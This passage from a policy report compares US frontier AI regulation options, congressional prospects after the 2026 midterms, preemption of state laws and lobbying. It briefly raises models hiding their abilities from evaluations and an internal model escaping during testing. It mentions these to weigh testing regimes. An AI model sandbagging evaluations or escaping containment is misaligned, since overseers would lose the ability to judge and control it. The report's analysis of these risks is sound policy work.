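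| Agency licensing | The agency | The agency, if it can hire | The agency | Taxpayers or fee-paying companies; customers who wait |
| Pacing | Auditors inside the company | The auditors and a public agency | The legislature sets the limit and an agency applies it | Companies and their customers |
| Long halt | Inspectors who track chips | Inspectors understand the chips; nobody has a new model to judge | Governments jointly | Companies, and everyone who would have benefited from the AI |

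The packages also differ in the mistakes they tend to lead to and in who supports them. The last column of the table below gives a warning sign that people outside the company could observe.

| Package | More likely mistake | Supporters | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation under the accord | Allowing a dangerous model | The White House and the six signatories | A company repeats an incident after declaring its repairs adequate |
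| Capacity first | Allowing a dangerous model while officials are still hiring | Winter and Bullock | Posts stay empty, and officials learn of new abilities from press releases |
| Licensed private verification | Allowing a dangerous model | Obernolte, Trahan and Fathom; OpenAI supports mandatory audits | Developers switch to lenient verifiers, or verifiers miss planted flaws |
| Agency licensing | Delaying or blocking a harmless model | Gottheimer and Lawler, for reviews before release; Anthropic, for a power to block | Reviews overrun, or the agency approves everything |
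| Pacing | Delaying harmless models | The AI Futures Project and Amodei | Test scores keep rising at the old rate |
| Long halt | Losing the benefits of AI that would have been safe | MIRI | Chips go missing, or nobody can say what would end the halt |

The first three packages tend to let too much through, because a developer may normally proceed unless someone intervenes. The other three make developers wait or slow down, so they tend to hold too much back. But if a licence is granted automatically after a deadline, an understaffed regulator can let too much through instead.

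Every package except self-regulation needs public experts, so spending on that expertise now is useful whichever of them a government adopts later. A government could also start with private verifiers and later give an agency the power to refuse the most dangerous models. But starting with a mild package is safe only if officials notice when it fails and legislators then act.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

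People who support different packages often disagree about how soon AI will automate AI research. An early date, such as Wiblin's 2027, weakens the case for building capacity first and for holding reviews only at release. METR's measurements at Anthropic provide early evidence, and evaluators could narrow the range of estimates by repeating them at other companies.

People also disagree about whether tests of AI models work, and private verification and agency licensing both rely on them. If models can hide their abilities, either system would give dangerous models official approval. A limit on chips would then look better, because inspectors can count chips without testing a model. Researchers could get some evidence about whether tests work by planting flaws in models to see if testers find them, and by running tests that resemble real use.

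The case for pacing or a halt depends more on whether foreign rivals would slow down too. Intelligence agencies can estimate how far behind Chinese developers are, but probably only a trial agreement would show whether China would comply.

Even with good answers to all these questions, people would still disagree about values. One person may accept a 1% chance of catastrophe in exchange for faster medical research, while another finds any such chance outrageous. Someone with a fatal disease loses far more from a ten-year delay than a healthy child does. Some people fear a government that can switch off a company's products more than they fear the company. And some would accept extra danger to keep their own country ahead, which makes little sense to people who value lives equally everywhere.

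The dispute between Scott Alexander and MIRI shows how far apart two sides can remain because of their values alone. MIRI thinks AI is far more dangerous than Alexander does. Suppose its researchers came to accept his 20% chance that AI destroys the world and a 50% chance of severe social decline without AI (his estimate is "more than 50%"). Suppose also that AI would prevent the decline if it did not destroy the world.

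Count the harm of severe decline as 1 and the harm of extinction as *k*. The expected harm is then 0.5 under a permanent halt and 0.2 × *k* if development goes ahead. The two are equal when:

*k* = 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5

Anyone who thinks extinction is more than 2.5 times as bad as severe decline should prefer the halt, and anyone else should prefer to build AI. A person who cares mainly about people alive today might choose a fairly low ratio, since severe decline would also ruin or end many of those lives. A person who also counts everyone who might have lived later would choose a ratio in the thousands or higher. MIRI could therefore accept all of Alexander's facts and still consistently demand a halt. The calculation leaves out AI's other benefits, which people would also have to decide how to value.

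### The White House and the new Congress

The Trump administration has opposed binding state and federal AI safety laws. Broadband Breakfast reported that in February 2026 the administration told the leader of Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's frontier AI bill and considered the bill "unfixable". In March it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

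The administration has still been willing to control companies, and in June it used export rules to take Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market. LawAI, a legal think tank, argues that it is a serious problem to use powers never designed for frontier AI and give the company no due process, and that legislation should fix this as soon as possible. A statute would constrain officials as well as developers, which may be one reason the White House has preferred voluntary agreements and existing powers.

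The elections of 3 November gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress for the first time since 2023, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). They took Senate seats from Republicans in states including Texas and Kansas. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democratic majority at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. The new Congress meets in January 2027.

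AI bills introduced in the current Congress will lapse when it ends, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. In September, 107 House Democrats asked the Speaker to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined package in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A December vote would have been the last chance to pass it under a Republican majority. In the new House, the bill will probably return to the Energy and Commerce Committee, which the Democrat Frank Pallone is in line to lead (Keith, 2026, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*).

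House members from both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Its more than two dozen members plan to help write bills and respond quickly to AI incidents. Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to become Speaker, has not ruled out a special panel on AI. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against such a panel because it would take over part of their work.

### What the public wants

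NPR attributes the result mainly to anger about the cost of living and perceived corruption, but AI seems to have mattered too. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. They don't give the exact question or the sample size. An exit poll also covers only people who voted, and this figure combines AI with data centres. A voter angry about a new data centre's effect on electricity bills may have no opinion on whether an agency should license models.

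Wiblin, who wants much stricter rules, thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the swing. He reports that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if this slows development. He also reports that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. He doesn't give the question wording, sample or date for these figures, so they deserve less weight than a published survey. The question about safety rules does include a drawback, slower development, but people might answer differently if they were told the delay would last ten years.

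Local votes on data centres are firmer evidence of what people will support, though on a narrower subject. Most measures to restrict data centres passed in November. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* points out that 21 of the successful ones were in Ohio, and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning requirements. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, said voters increasingly connect AI with data centres and surveillance.

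All this suggests broad support for doing something about AI. It gives legislators very little guidance on which of the six packages to choose.

### Working around the veto

A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which a minority can use to block a vote. If every Democrat supported an AI bill, it would need four Republican votes. Wiblin thinks that is achievable, because several Republican senators, including Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, have pushed for action on AI.

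A presidential veto is much harder to overcome, because an override takes two thirds of each chamber. If every member voted, supporters would need 67 senators and 290 representatives. Given the majorities Lau and colleagues report, at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives would have to join every Democrat. Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Democrats won, but added that "at some point we'll probably make deals".

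Congress can improve the chances of AI provisions becoming law by attaching them to bills the president badly needs, such as the annual defence bill or the 12 bills that fund the government. The president can still veto these bills, but has more to lose by doing so. Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him.

This method suits funding for capacity better than it suits a licensing system. In November, Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, $77 million more than the year before. Their plan includes more than $60 million to fill critical posts, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. But most spending bills fund only one year, so the next Congress could cut the money again. A licensing system needs permanent legal powers and would be much harder to negotiate in the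 last days before a funding deadline.

The defence bill can include permanent law. By the end of November, members of both parties were trying to add chip export limits to it, and both parties' leaders in the House supported them. Export limits do not slow American developers, which probably explains why they attract more votes than pacing does.

Opponents of AI rules can also attach their measures to larger bills. In 2025 Republicans tried to add a block on state AI laws to the defence bill, then dropped it (*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*). Legislators could trade away a hastily attached safety rule just as quickly.

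Congress can use some of its powers without the president's signature. Committees can question executives under oath, and the Senate can refuse to confirm nominees whose views on AI it rejects. Neither power can stop a training run, but hearings could bring out facts that make a later bill easier to pass.

Wiblin expects that the president or two thirds of Congress will accept a real slowdown only after another incident at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack. At a debate in Washington on 1 December, a state legislator, an industry lobbyist and Butler all doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. For now, money, incident reporting and chip controls have the best prospects of being adopted, while pacing is much less likely and a halt has almost no chance.

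### Private verifiers or an agency

Legislators who want binding rules disagree about who should judge the models. The FRONTIER Act, from Obernolte and Trahan, would have the largest developers hire licensed private verifiers. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, wants a government agency to judge the models. He called Trump's June order on voluntary reviews a step in the right direction but said its voluntary nature "lacks real teeth" (*Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office, 2026).

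On 10 November Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to each covered model before its first release, and again after substantial changes. They would also have to hand over information about training, safety tests and release plans. The agency would have 30 days, extendable once by another 30, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could release the model without them if the government missed its deadline.

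Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace the government. He is clearly right about clearances, because someone who can't read classified weapons research can't tell whether a model's answer gives away something new. His point about capacity also applies to public agencies, which struggle to hire people who understand frontier models. Under his bill, a shortage of staff at the NSA would lead to automatic permission.

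The two bills also call for reviews of different things. The review in Gottheimer's bill would take place shortly before customers get a model, so it would not catch an internal model that escapes during testing, as OpenAI's did in July. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would assess how a company manages danger all year, including its internal use of models, but they could not hold back a release.

Congress could adopt both, with the NSA testing models for weapons and hacking abilities before release and private verifiers monitoring developers' work between releases. This would cost developers more, but it would give each job to the people better able to do it. A civilian agency such as CAISI should probably publish the results, since the NSA has little experience explaining its conclusions to the public.

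A disagreement about whom to trust underlies the practical arguments. People who fear political favouritism may prefer several competing verifiers to one secretive agency, while people who fear companies will not want a developer to choose and pay its own verifier. National advantage matters to both camps. Gottheimer presents the reviews he proposes as a way to "win the race the right way" (New Jersey 101.5, *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*).

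### Whether federal law should replace state law

Preemption, in which a national law displaces state laws on the same subject, has caused more trouble in Congress than any safety rule. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) traces this history.

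The executive branch has had some influence on state AI law without winning in court. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI law, and the state replaced it with a weaker one before any judge ruled. The Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission can preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

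Industry's main argument is that companies need a single set of rules. Matt Schruers leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies. He cites online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they need to do it. He also warns that small firms may withdraw from states where they can't afford to comply.

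CCIA's chief economist estimated in 2025 that preempting state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. State legislatures passed 131 AI laws in 2025, and the estimate covers state AI laws in general, not just those on frontier development.

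The case for preemption is weaker for frontier safety laws. Only California, New York and Illinois have them, and the heaviest duties fall on large developers, which can afford to comply with three similar sets of rules.

In June, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze in Obernolte and Trahan's first draft. They predicted that companies would use it in court to get state measures struck down. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose bill the White House opposed, said that "three years is a lifetime in AI". A developer that finishes a new model every three months would finish 12 in that time.

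The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The word "new" could be read as sparing existing laws, but Rep. Trahan's office says the clause targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. Congress should state in the text whether existing laws would survive, so that the question isn't left to a court.

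Timing is another weakness. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety plans, and verifiers might not start work for well over a year. If the bill overrode state laws as soon as the president signed it, developers would have fewer duties in the meantime than they do now. AVERI, a group that promotes independent AI audits, supports the bill but wants state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements are ready, according to a statement published by Capitol Releases. Congress could easily make this change, which would be hard to object to.

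On 19 November Trahan proposed a larger change, known as floor preemption, which would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. Someone would still have to decide which law protects people more. Suppose a state requires reports within 72 hours but only after someone has died, while the federal law allows 15 days but also covers near misses. A court could keep the stricter deadline and the broader definition, but companies would then have to follow a mixture of the two laws.

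Floor preemption also weakens the political bargain behind the bill. LawAI says Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that preempted state laws before he persuaded Trahan. Full preemption gave Republicans and many companies a reason to accept new duties. Trahan's changes also add audits and disclosure for AI that helps build new models. Obernolte has not agreed to her changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Her version would protect the public better if it became law, but Trump has less reason to sign it.

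States may act first. Democrats gained six governorships in November and now hold 30, and Fiefia plans to bring back his bill. Each new state law gives companies another reason to want a national one, which may do more to get a law through Congress than any argument about safety.

### Lobbying and the interests of large developers

AI companies have lobbied for some rules and against others. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that a top OpenAI executive had endorsed mandatory third-party reviews. CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill in May, but he signed it. Leading the Future, a political group backed by technology investors, planned to spend millions of dollars against the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act.

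Lobbying has sometimes worked very well. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. These sales could shorten the American lead that pacing proposals depend on.

Critics suspect that large developers support regulation because it hurts smaller rivals more. Suppose, for example, that yearly audits and the staff to prepare for them cost $10 million a year for a company that spends $1 billion on AI development over three years. That is 3% of its annual spending. The same work might cost three times as much for Alder, the invented company that spends $30 billion over three years, but that $30 million would be only 0.3% of its annual spending.

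amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* worries more about a shortage of assessors. If only three firms could do the work and each appointment took nine months, the queue would keep new companies out as effectively as a ban. The newsletter concedes that the FRONTIER Act requires licensed verifiers only for the very largest developers, so a small start-up would not join that queue. The charge therefore fits the bill's yearly audits better than its verifiers.

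Pacing could favour established companies more. The AI Futures Project's rule would make developers use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers. Birch, the invented laboratory with no products, has no customers, so most of its chips would stand idle. A legislature could exempt newcomers below a set size, but Birch's model may be as dangerous as Alder's.

A rule can be good even if a company supports it out of self-interest. Legislators can learn more from what the company opposes. A developer that wants mandatory audits but resists any public power to refuse a release may be supporting the part of a law that restricts it least. Disclosing meetings between companies and the officials who write the detailed rules would also help, because much of the lobbying will come after Congress has voted.

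### Who makes the choice in the EU and China

The European Union already has a law, the AI Act, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments passed in 2024. The European Commission enforces its rules for general-purpose models. A new Commission president can enforce the act less eagerly but cannot cancel it the way Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on AI. The Commission can also raise or lower the act's compute threshold without a new law, while the FRONTIER Act would let officials only raise its threshold.

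In China, the Communist Party leadership makes the choice and regulators carry it out. Since 2023 companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering the public generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The rules do not apply to AI that a company develops but does not offer to the public, so they leave much the same gap around internal use as many Western laws. The leadership can change direction much faster than Congress, but people outside the leadership have little power to object to its decisions or find out the reasons for them.

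### Review dates and expiry clauses

Because many of the facts are uncertain, a legislature should expect to get some of its choices wrong. A review date requires officials to examine a rule at a set time, but the rule stays in force if they do nothing. An expiry clause ends the rule on a fixed date unless the legislature votes to keep it.

Expiry clauses do not always produce a careful second decision. Congress put end dates on several surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act and then extended them repeatedly until they lapsed in 2020. It let its 1994 ban on certain semi-automatic weapons expire in 2004. In the Senate, 41 members can usually block a renewal, so an expiry clause gives a rule's opponents a great deal of power.

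An AI law should therefore have different expiry rules for different provisions. If reporting duties had an expiry date, developers could escape them by persuading 41 senators to block the renewal. Those duties should continue until Congress repeals them, with regular reviews. Emergency powers should expire quickly, because officials might otherwise keep them after the danger has passed.

Preemption should expire too. If Congress let it lapse, states could write their own rules again, so congressional inaction would not leave the public without protection. The June draft would have ended preemption after three years unless Congress renewed it. The official summary of the FRONTIER Act gives no end date, which makes its preemption harder to reverse than that of the draft it replaced.

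A review is also more useful if the law specifies in advance what reviewers must look for. Congress could require the Government Accountability Office to report on the warning signs for the package it chose, such as how many verifiers missed planted flaws or how many agency reviews ran past their deadlines. The report should arrive at least six months before the vote to give legislators time to write a replacement.

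An expiry clause can end a rule but cannot undo everything that happened while the rule was in force. If a lenient law lets a developer publish dangerous weights, a later, stricter law cannot recall them. A strict law can also do lasting damage, because researchers may move abroad and patients may die waiting for treatments that AI would have helped to find. A legislature should therefore be most cautious about mistakes it could no longer correct at the review date.
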